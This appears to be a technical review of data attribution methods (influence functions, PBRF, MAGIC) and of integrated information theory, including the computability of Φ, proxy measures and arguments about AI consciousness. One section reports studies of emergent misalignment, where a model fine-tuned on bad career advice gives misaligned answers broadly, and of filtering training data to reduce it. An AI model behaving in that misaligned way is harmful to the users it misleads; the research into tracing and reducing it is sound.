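- The formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny reweighting to full removal.
- Practical programs calculate H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) only roughly.

The different starting point, the penalty and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap in every neural network tested. These three are differences between what the formula calculates and what people wanted to know, not mistakes in the calculation.

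### What the estimates do approximate

Bae and colleagues call the quantity that influence functions track the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

average of D(new prediction, current prediction) − ε·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_now‖².

D measures how far the model's prediction on a training example has moved, and λ is the constant added to the Hessian. The PBRF thus describes a model that fits z less well but otherwise stays close to its current predictions and parameters. Bae and colleagues compared the formula's estimates with both kinds of retraining and with the PBRF, on networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows rank correlations for the change in test loss:

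| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples removed per network, a correlation between −0.45 and 0.45 is compatible with chance. All five correlations with the PBRF are outside that range. The influence function, which researchers had used as a proxy for retraining, thus turned out to estimate the PBRF, another well-defined quantity, fairly well. It is not yet an approximation in the strict sense, because a correlation does not bound the error, and the correlation of 0.52 for LeNet is too low to trust a ranking. But anyone who doubts an estimate can compute the PBRF for that example, which in these tests took half as many passes through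 the data as the original training.

The PBRF describes which of the current model's other outputs would change if it fitted a given example less well. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough to find influential or mislabelled examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets its results similarly, as showing how a model's grammatical preferences respond to extra weight on a sentence.

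The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) doesn't show whether the model would have learned a behaviour without the example. An early document might have steered training towards one of two equally good solutions. Retraining without that document could lead to the other solution, but the PBRF stays near the one that training found. Determining whether a dataset was necessary for a dangerous ability requires knowing what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

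Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier for which they could compute several kinds of influence exactly. They ranked training examples by the effect of taking one extra training step on each one, and again by how the optimum changes when the example's weight changes slightly. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated.

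### Influence functions on language models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries. The EK-FAC method avoids storing them by treating each layer separately and building its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with a few million. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They took the PBRF as their target because they knew the classical assumptions failed. When they inspected the results, surface features of the text seemed to drive much of the influence.

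Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such results by training GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a given grammatical feature or fact. For test items that only the model with the full data got right, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence. For phrases like "there are few", up to 86% of these sentences contained the feature. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", even though a keyword search always found sentences containing reflexives. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

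Relevant documents are harder to find when many of them state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents stated each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share recovered fell from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC and from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK, both gradient-based methods. Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, which obscures the signal from the few words that matter. Scoring only the most relevant words, with a different loss, raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points.

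But this test doesn't measure leave-one-out effects. If 50 documents state a fact and one is removed, the model would probably still learn the fact from the other 49. A method that perfectly predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining could therefore give all 50 documents scores close to zero, and might do badly at finding them.

### Following one training run

Newer methods return to the original question but keep the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so that removing an example has one definite effect on a particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of training to compute how a tiny change in each example's weight would affect the model's output. This method needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached an optimum, but the output must change smoothly with the example weights, and some training methods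 need adjusting for this to hold. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Researchers test data attribution methods by retraining the model on random subsets of the data and comparing the results with the summed scores of the examples in each subset. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves one example out of a single training step and replays the rest of the run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tests the attribution method MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch.

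| Model | What the researchers left out | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | A random 1% of the data | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | A random 1% of the data | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | One example from one step | 0.73–0.84 | Deng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned | One example from one step | 0.28–0.67 | Deng and colleagues |
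| 152 million parameters, 100 steps of pretraining | Sampled blocks of text | 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| 86 million parameters, all of pretraining | Sampled blocks of text | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |

On the Gemma model, older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed, as do predictions of the mean of ten numbers. In Deng and colleagues' tests, accuracy was highest at low learning rates, where each step changes the model less. Accuracy roughly halved for both language models when the method assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one used.

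The last row matters most for large models because it is the only one that covers all of pretraining. The derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 10^53 over 30,518 steps. This is too large for the number format, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the derivative made the scores finite but barely better than chance. For now, these methods can predict the results of retraining over a short stretch of training or a fine-tuning run, but not over a full pretraining run.

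They are also precise only for the run they follow. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new rankings of individual blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. Patterns for whole types of data, such as worked examples, still carried over.

### Groups of examples

Adding up individual scores can fail badly for groups. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case where a model learns something only if its data include group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group has no effect, so all four leave-one-out scores are zero, and their sum predicts that removing groups 1 and 2 together is harmless. In fact the model then fails. (Shapley values would give each group 1/4, which still predicts only half of the loss.)

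Lee and colleagues saw something similar in their arithmetic model. Worked examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Yet the model solved none of 200 test problems when the worked examples were removed, and 148 when the same number of random blocks were removed instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of the difference.

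### Tracing misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to find which examples contribute most. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the data and trained again, with 12 runs for each method of choosing what to remove. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made little difference, and neither did removing the examples that a separate classifier rated most harmful.

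This finding doesn't depend on how accurately the scores predict the results of retraining, because Paulo and colleagues used them only to choose which examples to remove, and then retrained the model. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced misaligned traits in every setting it tested. But filtering did not make the career-advice data safe. A random 5% of it was enough to produce about as much misalignment as the full set, so a developer who removed the worst fifth would still have a misaligned model. The most influential examples also differed between models, and scores from one model worked less well for filtering another's data. A developer who computes scores on a small model therefore has to retrain the large one to find out whether the scores work for it.

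## Integrated information and why it cannot be computed for real systems

The amount of consciousness that integrated information theory (IIT) assigns to a brain may not have a definite value. Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2004, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from features that they think every experience has, such as being a single whole, and ask what a physical system would need to have them. They conclude that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a system. Φ measures how much of this structure there is, which they take to be the amount of consciousness.

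Many philosophers think that a being has moral status if it has experiences, so a formula for consciousness would bear on how people should treat AI systems. If IIT is right, behaviour cannot establish whether a system is conscious, because two systems that behave identically can have very different values of Φ. But Φ alone would not settle a system's moral status. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory's quantities could capture a capacity for suffering.

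### Two units that copy each other

The basic idea is easiest to see in a simpler measure, of the kind David Balduzzi and Tononi published in 2008. Suppose units A and B are each on or off, each copies the other's state at every step, and all four past states are treated as equally likely. If A is now on and B is off, A must have been off and B on one step ago. The present state narrows the four possible past states to one, which is 2 bits of information.

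To measure each unit alone, we replace its input from the other with random noise. A's present state depends only on B's past, so it carries no information about A's own past, and the same is true of B. The parts give 0 bits, so the whole has 2 bits more than its parts.

If each unit copies itself instead, the present state of the pair still gives 2 bits about its past. But each unit alone gives 1 bit about its own past, so the whole gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits more than its parts, because the two units don't interact. Larger systems can be divided in many ways, and the theory uses the division that makes the least difference.

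### The calculation in version 4.0

Version 4.0 has two main quantities. System integrated information, written φₛ, determines which set of units is a subject of experience. Φ measures the structure of that subject. For the two units that copy each other, with A on and B off, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List the probability of every next state given every present state. These probabilities must describe what happens when someone sets the system to each state, not just what it does when left alone.
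2. Take a candidate set of units and find the next state with the highest value of p · log₂(p/p₀). Here p is the state's probability given the present one, and p₀ is its average probability over all present states. For the pair, A will certainly be off and B on, so p is 1, p₀ is 1/4 and the value is 2. If unreliable copying lowered p to 1/2, the value would fall to 1/2. A similar formula selects a past state.
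3. Divide the candidate into parts, replace connections between them with noise, and calculate p · log₂(p/p′), where p′ is the selected state's new probability. Cutting one connection lowers the probability to 1/2, for a loss of 1, and cutting both lowers it to 1/4, for a loss of 2. For each division, keep the smaller of the losses for the past and the future. Then find the division with the smallest loss relative to the number of possible connections it cuts. Here the two cuts tie at 1 per connection, and the theory's rule is to use the larger loss, so φₛ is 2.
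4. Compare candidates that share units. Only the one with the highest φₛ is a subject, and the rest do not count. A alone has no effect on itself, so its φₛ is 0 and the pair wins.
5. For each subset of the winner's units, find the units whose past and future states it specifies most irreducibly. This gives a "distinction" with its own value. When causes or effects of distinctions involve the same unit in the same state, the overlap is a "relation", which also has a value. Φ is the sum of all these values.

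In the pair, A specifies the past and future of B, and B specifies those of A. Each of these two distinctions has a value of 1. Each distinction also adds a relation with a value of 1, because its cause and effect involve the same unit in the same state. Φ is the sum of these four values, which is 4.

A high φₛ doesn't imply a high Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units, each of which copies the one before it with 98% reliability. Its φₛ is 1.74. In the state they analysed, the ring has six distinctions with a value of 0.956 each and four relations with a value of 0.478 each, which add up to a Φ of 7.65. A network of six units with more varied connections has 27 distinctions and over 1.5 million relations, and its Φ is 11,452.

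They also compare three networks that each produce an output after every eighth coin, like a tollbooth. Two have a φₛ of 2, but their Φ values are 21.0 and 3.6. The third has a φₛ of 0, so it isn't a subject and splits into three smaller ones.

A small error in φₛ can cause a large error in Φ, because φₛ determines which candidate set of units Φ is calculated for. One of the six-unit networks has a φₛ of 0.15, but four of its units alone have 0.27, so only those four form the subject. If estimates of φₛ could be wrong by up to 0.1, the gap of 0.12 would be too small to rank the two reliably. Someone who ranked them wrongly would calculate Φ for the wrong set of units.

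### The cost of the searches

Most published results on computing Φ concern version 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. In that version, Φ measures how much a cut changes the whole cause-effect structure. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) report in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* that the running time for n on-off units grows as n·53ⁿ. They put the practical limit at 10 to 12 units, unless researchers make special assumptions about the system. Twelve units would take on the order of 6 × 10²¹ steps.

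*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker, 2023) calculates that the time grows as 13ⁿ instead. It cites running times of 1 second for three units, 16 seconds for five and 9,900 seconds for seven. The 9,900-fold increase between three and seven units is much closer to the 29,000-fold increase predicted by this formula than to the 18-million-fold increase predicted by the other. Even if each extra unit multiplies the time by only 13, a system of 20 units would take the same computer about 95 billion years.

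These figures describe exhaustive searches and don't rule out faster methods. Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, studied networks in which all the units in a region are interchangeable. For 100 such units, only the number that are on matters, which reduces about 10³⁰ states to 101. But Aguilera also simplified the definition of Φ, for example by assuming that each set of units constrains only its own past and future, so the results are exact only for a modified measure.

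Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis in version 4.0 is possible only for idealised systems of a few units. The searches over candidates, divisions and distinctions are nested, and researchers would have to repeat them at every "grain" (a choice of units, states and time step). A system of six units can have up to 63 distinctions and about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations, although a formula can sum the relations' values without listing them.

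Even the first step is infeasible for a brain, because someone would have to put the brain into every possible state. A system of just 266 on-off units has as many states as the observable universe has atoms, using Szeider's figure for atoms. Albantakis and colleagues describe tight bounds on φₛ and Φ as an active area of research. Such bounds would turn some estimates into genuine approximations.

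### Ties that leave several values

Hanson and Walker show that version 3.0 often doesn't give a single answer, even for a tiny system. The calculation has six nested steps, each of which picks a minimum or a maximum. One step matches each set of units with the units whose past or future it constrains most irreducibly. When several choices tie, the probabilities that go with them differ, and later steps use those probabilities.

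For example, suppose an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B, each take input from both gates, and both are off. A's state constrains A's past, B's past and their joint past equally well, with a score of 1/6 each. A's contribution alone, compared with a structure that specifies nothing, is 5/36 if we choose both units for past and future, but 5/72 if we choose only A. For the whole system, Hanson and Walker found 83 possible values of Φ, including zero. On a strict reading, the theory therefore doesn't determine whether this pair of gates is conscious.

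They found the same problem in published work. A three-unit model of cell division in yeast had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, of which the original study reported only 0.09. Of the ten systems they examined, only the pair of units that copy each other had a single value, and three could have either a zero or a positive Φ. They discuss four earlier proposals for breaking ties:

| Rule for tied choices | Hanson and Walker's objection |
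|---|---|
| Take the largest set of units, as Oizumi and colleagues suggested | Tied sets can be the same size, as in a system of three majority gates |
| Take the smallest set | Tied sets can again be the same size |
| Add up the tied values | This discards the probabilities that are supposed to describe the quality of the experience |
| Take none of them | Φ is then zero for systems that are clearly integrated, such as the AND and OR gates |

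Hanson and Walker also argue that ties must become more common as systems grow, because the number of choices rises faster than the number of possible scores. But they miscount when they say there are at most n² ways to assign n units of probability to n states. Each of the n units can go to any of the n states, which gives up to nⁿ ways. With the corrected count, it no longer follows that ties must occur. Ties often come from symmetry, and a large system with connections of many different strengths might have few of them.

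In the preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) give new rules for choosing between tied cause or effect states. They select the state with the highest φₛ and, if there is still a tie, the one with the highest Φ. They expect any remaining ties to involve structures that are identical from the system's own perspective. Because a maximum is a single number, these rules largely answer the objection that Φ has many values, but they require another search.

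Ties between overlapping candidates work differently. If two of them share the highest φₛ, neither is a subject, and the next best unique candidate is the subject instead. Suppose two overlapping sets both have a φₛ of 0.5 and a third has 0.3. The third is the subject, but if one of the first two rose to 0.501, that set would be. No estimate with a margin of error, however small, could establish an exact tie. In the published paper, Albantakis and colleagues say that the treatment of ties remains open to further evaluation.

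Barrett and Mediano (2019) point out in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that version 3.0 also depends on an arbitrary choice of distance. If two states differ by 3 in one unit and 4 in another, the distance between them could be 7, 5 or 4, depending on the rule. Version 4.0 replaces the distance with the formula p · log₂(p/p₀), which Albantakis and colleagues derive from three properties they think any such measure should have. This answers the objection for anyone who accepts those properties.

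### Systems with memory

The more serious problem, which leaves Φ without a value for brains, is that the present state alone may not determine the probabilities of the next one. Barrett and Mediano illustrate this with a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. Suppose we record only whether the number is above zero, and it currently is. If the number is 1, the chance that it will still be above zero after the next step is 50%. If it is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the chance is 95%.

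Earlier records would help with prediction, because if they show that the number has only just risen above zero, it must be 1. A description has memory when earlier states improve predictions in this way. When information is missing, IIT normally treats all possibilities as equally likely, but no probability distribution can do this for infinitely many numbers.

The theory requires a maximum over all grains, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by choosing a description without memory. Barrett and colleagues argue that even one grain with memory leaves the result undefined. Models of brains have memory at many levels, from currents through cell membranes to electrical activity at the scalp. Published calculations avoid the issue by using toy systems and assuming that their units have no smaller parts. A computer chip has the same difficulty despite its discrete states and clock, because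 its changing voltages provide other possible grains.

Continuous quantities are a further problem because they may have no uniform distribution. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, for example, has none because it has no exact upper or lower limit. Rounding the voltage to a finite number of levels makes a uniform distribution possible, but the result may then depend on the rounding. If two units copy each other's level exactly, the simple measure gives 2 bits for two levels, 20 bits for 1,024 levels and 40 bits for about a million. With perfect copying, the maximum over all grains would therefore be infinite. Noise would limit the increase in a real system, but Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the theory's quantities always stay bounded.

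### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to give equal probability to every history of a certain length, rather than to every present state, and see whether the answer converges as the histories get longer. Barrett and Mediano show that this doesn't work in general, because the answer need not converge for some systems, including the random walk.

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, define a general form of IIT that includes version 3.0 and a quantum version as special cases. They say it removes several assumptions that Barrett and Mediano had criticised. Barrett and colleagues describe the relevant suggestion as using whole future trajectories instead of only the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation must still predict one part of a system without knowing the state of another. It does this by assigning probabilities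 to the unknown part's present state, but if the system has memory, those probabilities don't determine what happens next.

Another possible response comes from version 4.0, in which Albantakis and colleagues want to start from the smallest units anyone can observe and manipulate, and build larger units from them. If a complete description at the smallest scale had no memory, it might supply the probabilities missing at larger scales. This would require a finite set of smallest units that change in discrete steps, but the most successful theories in physics use continuous fields and continuous time. Albantakis and colleagues list a possible conflict with physics among the ways IIT could be wrong.

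Barrett and Mediano suggest a more radical change, calculating Φ from a system's structure at a single instant, perhaps from the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field. Such a formula would need no probabilities for past or future states and no choice of grain. It would also make causal mechanisms less central to IIT, which currently identifies experience with causal structure. Nobody has yet produced such a formula, and Barrett and colleagues take no position on whether a satisfactory one is possible.

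## Measures used in place of integrated information

Researchers testing integrated information theory on brains have to measure something other than Φ. Most of their measures keep one of the theory's ideas, that a whole should carry information its parts lack, but omit the searches and interventions that make Φ infeasible to compute. They use recordings of a system's undisturbed activity.

*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compares six of these measures. The table applies each of them to two units that are either on or off. In the third column, each unit copies the other, and all four joint states are equally common. In the last column, the units never change, and both are on in half the recordings and off in the rest.

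| Measure | What it measures | Units copy each other | Units always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Bits the whole's past gives about its present, minus the bits each part's past gives about its own present | 2 | −1 |
| Stochastic interaction | Extra uncertainty about the past when an observer looks at the parts separately | 2 | 0 |
| Decoder-based Φ* | Information lost by a decoder that ignores influences between the parts | 2 | 0 |
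| Geometric Φ | Distance to the most similar system with no influences between the parts | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated synergy | Information that only the parts together provide | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Causal density | Average information flow from one part to another | 1 | 0 |

The measures disagree even for two units that copy each other. Geometric Φ is 1 bit because it removes the influences between the parts but allows the parts to be correlated at any one moment. A system without those influences can therefore still reproduce whether the two units agree, which is one of the two bits. Integrated synergy has two values because researchers have not settled on a definition of the information that parts share.

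In the last column, the past of the pair gives 1 bit about its present. Each unit's past also gives 1 bit about its own present, so the whole-minus-sum measure is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The result is negative because the measure counts the shared bit once for the whole and subtracts it twice for the parts. If each unit copies itself, the measure is 0 when the pair is set to each of its four states, as in the 2008 version of Φ.

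Two units that copy each other stay constant once they agree, so their recordings would be identical to those of a system that also stays constant but has 0 bits of integrated information. Setting the pair to each of its four possible states gives 2 bits. No measure calculated from these recordings can distinguish the two systems.

Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new phrases in a string, measures only how varied a recording is. A recording of unconnected units that switch on and off at random gets a very high score.

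### Tests against Φ in small networks

Nilsen and colleagues compared several measures against exact values of Φ, using version 3.0 of the theory. They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six units, in which a unit turns on if its active excitatory inputs outnumber its active inhibitory ones. They put each network into every possible state, recorded what followed, and calculated Φ for 61,224 states. Most of the measures that take less computation than Φ give one number per network, so the team compared these with peak Φ, the highest value a network reaches in any state.

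| Method | Correlation with Φ, state by state | Correlation with peak Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Try only cuts that separate one unit from the rest | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Assume that cuts create no new mechanisms | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Assume the subject is every unit that could belong to a feedback loop | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| Assume the subject is the whole network | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| Count the states the network can reach | – | 0.827 |
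| Φ* | – | 0.816 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | – | 0.722 |
| Stochastic interaction | – | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.306 |

The first four methods are shortcuts in calculating Φ, and they were very accurate. But they still need the probability of every transition between states, and their running time still grows exponentially. A network of six units has 4,096 possible transitions and one of 20 has about a trillion, so the shortcuts let researchers study only slightly larger networks. In version 3.0 the subject is the set of units with the highest Φ, so the two shortcuts that assume which units form the subject can only underestimate Φ, with no limit on how large the underestimate could be.

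The measures that need less computation (the last five rows, which use rank correlations) did well partly because most of the networks were easy cases. These had a peak Φ of exactly 0, because they reduced to their parts, or exactly 1, typically because they contained a simple one-way loop. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.827 to 0.703 for the number of reachable states, from 0.816 to 0.698 for Φ*, and from 0.722 to 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity.

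For these three measures, a low score usually meant a low peak Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in peak Φ. Some had a high Φ* and almost no Φ. A low score could therefore help to rule out a high Φ in networks of this kind, but a high score is only weak evidence of a high Φ. Nilsen and colleagues think the measures may be useful for comparing groups of networks but not for judging individual ones. An earlier study of evolved networks of logic gates found lower correlations, so even among tiny systems the results depend on the kind of network.

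### Disagreement in larger networks

Mediano and colleagues tested their six measures on networks of eight nodes but did not calculate Φ for these networks. Each node has a continuous value, which at every step becomes a weighted sum of its inputs plus random noise. No two measures agreed throughout.

The measures can disagree widely even in a system of two nodes. As the noise in the two nodes becomes more correlated, geometric Φ stays the same and stochastic interaction grows without limit. Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density fall to zero, and the whole-minus-sum measure becomes negative. A neuroscientist who gave a patient a drug with this effect could report that integration had risen, fallen or not changed, depending on the measure.

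The measures agreed better when Mediano and colleagues used them to rank six networks, each with eight nodes but wired differently. All six measures put the fully connected network last, and four put a one-way ring first. The measures also formed three pairs with identical rankings: geometric Φ with integrated synergy, whole-minus-sum with Φ*, and stochastic interaction with causal density. However, the two measures in each pair had behaved differently in the two-node test. The rankings also depended on the overall strength of the connections. With weaker connections, the whole-minus-sum measure no longer put the ring first.

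If two measures move in opposite directions, at least one of them gives the wrong direction for Φ, assuming Φ has a value and changes. Agreement is less informative, because two measures can share an error.

### Measurements on brains

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) has the best practical record of these measures. To measure it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response at the scalp. They convert the response into a table of zeros and ones showing which areas respond at each moment, then calculate the table's Lempel–Ziv complexity, corrected for the amount of activity. The score is low if the response stays near the stimulated spot or is the same everywhere.

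According to Barrett and colleagues, PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) describes such clinical measures as "crude proxies", but also as the most sensitive and specific test for consciousness in unresponsive patients.

This record supports the use of PCI in people, whatever its relation to Φ, because researchers can check it against people whose state of consciousness they know independently. It also supports the general idea that human consciousness goes with widespread and varied brain activity. But Barrett and colleagues point out that weaker versions of the theory predict the same results, and arguably so do rival theories such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information being available throughout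 the brain. The results can't be used to calibrate PCI against Φ, because there is no Φ value for a brain to compare it with. A PCI threshold set on human patients also wouldn't mean anything for a computer.

Other researchers apply the real formula to a simplified description of the brain. In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) used recordings of neurons from 19 mice and 11 rats. Onoda sorted each animal's neurons into four groups and counted a group as "on" if any of its neurons fired within a short window. This gave 16 possible states, and Onoda used the observed frequencies of changes between them as the probabilities in version 4.0 of the theory.

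In the visual cortex of the mice, Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds, and it was lower in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness, as the theory predicts. But neurons also fire less in non-REM sleep. After Onoda deleted spikes at random to equalise the firing rates, the difference was no longer significant. Φ was still lower in REM sleep than in wakefulness, although the theory associates REM sleep with vivid dreams.

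Φ in the rats' frontal cortex was lower in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness with windows of 200 to 300 milliseconds. The difference remained after correction for firing rates, but only barely. With windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in non-REM sleep. The theory requires using the window that gives the highest value, but in waking rats Φ was still rising at 300 milliseconds, the longest window tested.

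These values are exact for the four-unit models but are only proxies for any quantity in the animals. The probabilities come from undisturbed activity, so they have the same weakness as the recordings of two units that always agree. Onoda also chose how to group the neurons rather than searching for the grouping.

### Theorems about Φ itself

Mathematicians can prove limits on Φ for systems far too large for it to be computed. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi start with the effect of cutting a connection, which replaces its input with noise. The new probability of an outcome is an average over both possible inputs. The actual input has half the weight, so the probability falls to no less than half its original value. Cutting k connections can therefore lower it by a factor of at most 2^k. The formula for integrated information takes the logarithm of this factor, so a mechanism (a set of units acting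 together) cannot have more integrated information than the number of connections cut.

Mechanisms that share units provably cannot all reach their individual maximums. Even so, the upper bound on Φ for N units is of order N² · 2^(2^N), which has over 300,000 digits when N is 20.

An upper bound doesn't show that any system gets close to it. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved the first lower bound for systems of growing size. The units form a ring, and each turns on if an odd number of three units are on: itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. For every ring of at least eight units whose size is not a multiple of three, Mayeux proved two results, which a computer has checked:

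- The whole ring is a subject in every state. Its system integrated information, the quantity that decides which set of units is a subject, is above 4, and that of every smaller set is below 4.
- When all the units are on, Φ is at least 2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2^(−N)/(2N) − 1, where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down.

The second result depends on relations, which are the overlaps between the causes and effects of different mechanisms. In a ring of 20 units, at least 50 mechanisms overlap in one unit. Any selection of them counts as a relation, and there are about 2^50, or 10^15, possible selections. Each adds very little to Φ, but together they raise it above 26 million. For 40 units, the lower bound is 1.8 × 10^46.

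Exact calculations of Φ stop at about a dozen units, and for rings of up to 11 units Mayeux's bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. Calculated values for small systems also cannot show how Φ will grow. The mechanisms in Mayeux's ring are all unbroken runs of neighbouring units. Such runs make up all seven possible sets of units in a ring of three and 13 of the 15 in a ring of four, but only 381 of about a million in a ring of 20. A system in which every set of units was a mechanism would therefore have similar values of Φ at small sizes, but its Φ would grow far faster at large ones. Mayeux at first expected the ring's Φ to grow doubly exponentially, and dropped the idea only after working out that the mechanisms had to be runs.

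These results make it harder to treat Φ as an amount of consciousness. When every unit in Mayeux's ring is on, the ring never changes, yet its Φ is enormous. Scott Aaronson raised a similar objection in 2014 about large grids of inactive logic gates. Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would have only minimal experience despite its high Φ, an empty space in which nothing happens. They would describe consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary over time. If they are right, a high Φ in a machine would not show that it had a rich experience.

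### The argument from hardware

Some proponents of the theory conclude that today's computers are not conscious in any meaningful sense, without calculating Φ for a single AI system. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts constrain one another. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that, for this theory, it makes no difference what the hardware could simulate at a higher level.
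2. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart and move data between them on a fixed schedule. When a chip runs a language model, the transistors working on one part of the model do not constrain those working on another, even if the algorithm combines their results.
3. Such hardware breaks up into many small subjects, each with a trivial Φ.
4. Software does not change the wiring, so no program can make the computer conscious to any significant degree.

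*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Findlay and colleagues published in 2024. A network of four units has a Φ of 391.25, while a computer of 117 units built to simulate it always produces the same output as the network but has a Φ below 6. The example cannot establish that a chip with billions of transistors also has a low Φ. That claim depends on the general description of hardware in the second and third steps.

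*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that taking hardware elements as the units is a choice made from outside the system. A simulation might have the right organisation at a coarser scale, with each unit made of many transistors. Proponents can answer that, under the theory's own rule, only the scale with the highest integrated information counts. But to apply that rule, they would have to show that integrated information is low at every scale, and Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has investigated how to search all the possible scales of a physical system. Strictly, Φ may have no value for a chip, for the same reason that it has none for a brain.

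Mayeux's theorem also shows that a chip's sparse wiring is not enough to keep Φ low, because each unit in the ring has only three inputs. Proponents need to show that the chip's actual layout breaks up into small subjects.

The argument is strongest as a conditional claim about current hardware. If the theory is correct, and if no coarser scale has higher integrated information, then a language model on an ordinary chip is not conscious to any significant degree, however intelligent it seems. The conclusion might be different for the same model on neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the brain by combining memory and processing in the same components. People who think the right computation is enough for consciousness reject the theory, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

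### Rewarding a language model for information

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a reward based on integrated information theory. They first tried Φ, but could compute it for only three units, and it worked poorly. They then switched to intrinsic information, an earlier step in calculating Φ. Intrinsic information is high when each state reliably leads to one particular next state and comes from one particular previous state. It does not test whether the whole exceeds its parts.

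To calculate the reward, they reduced the model's internal representation of each output token to four or five numbers, then set each number to 1 if it was above average and 0 otherwise. They counted how often one pattern of 1s and 0s followed another in the model's answers to the same prompt, and scored each token from these frequencies.

On a set of difficult science questions, the trained seven-billion-parameter model used up to 31% fewer tokens than the original model, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 23%, compared with 40% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. On a set of mathematics problems, its answers became up to 27% shorter with no loss of accuracy.

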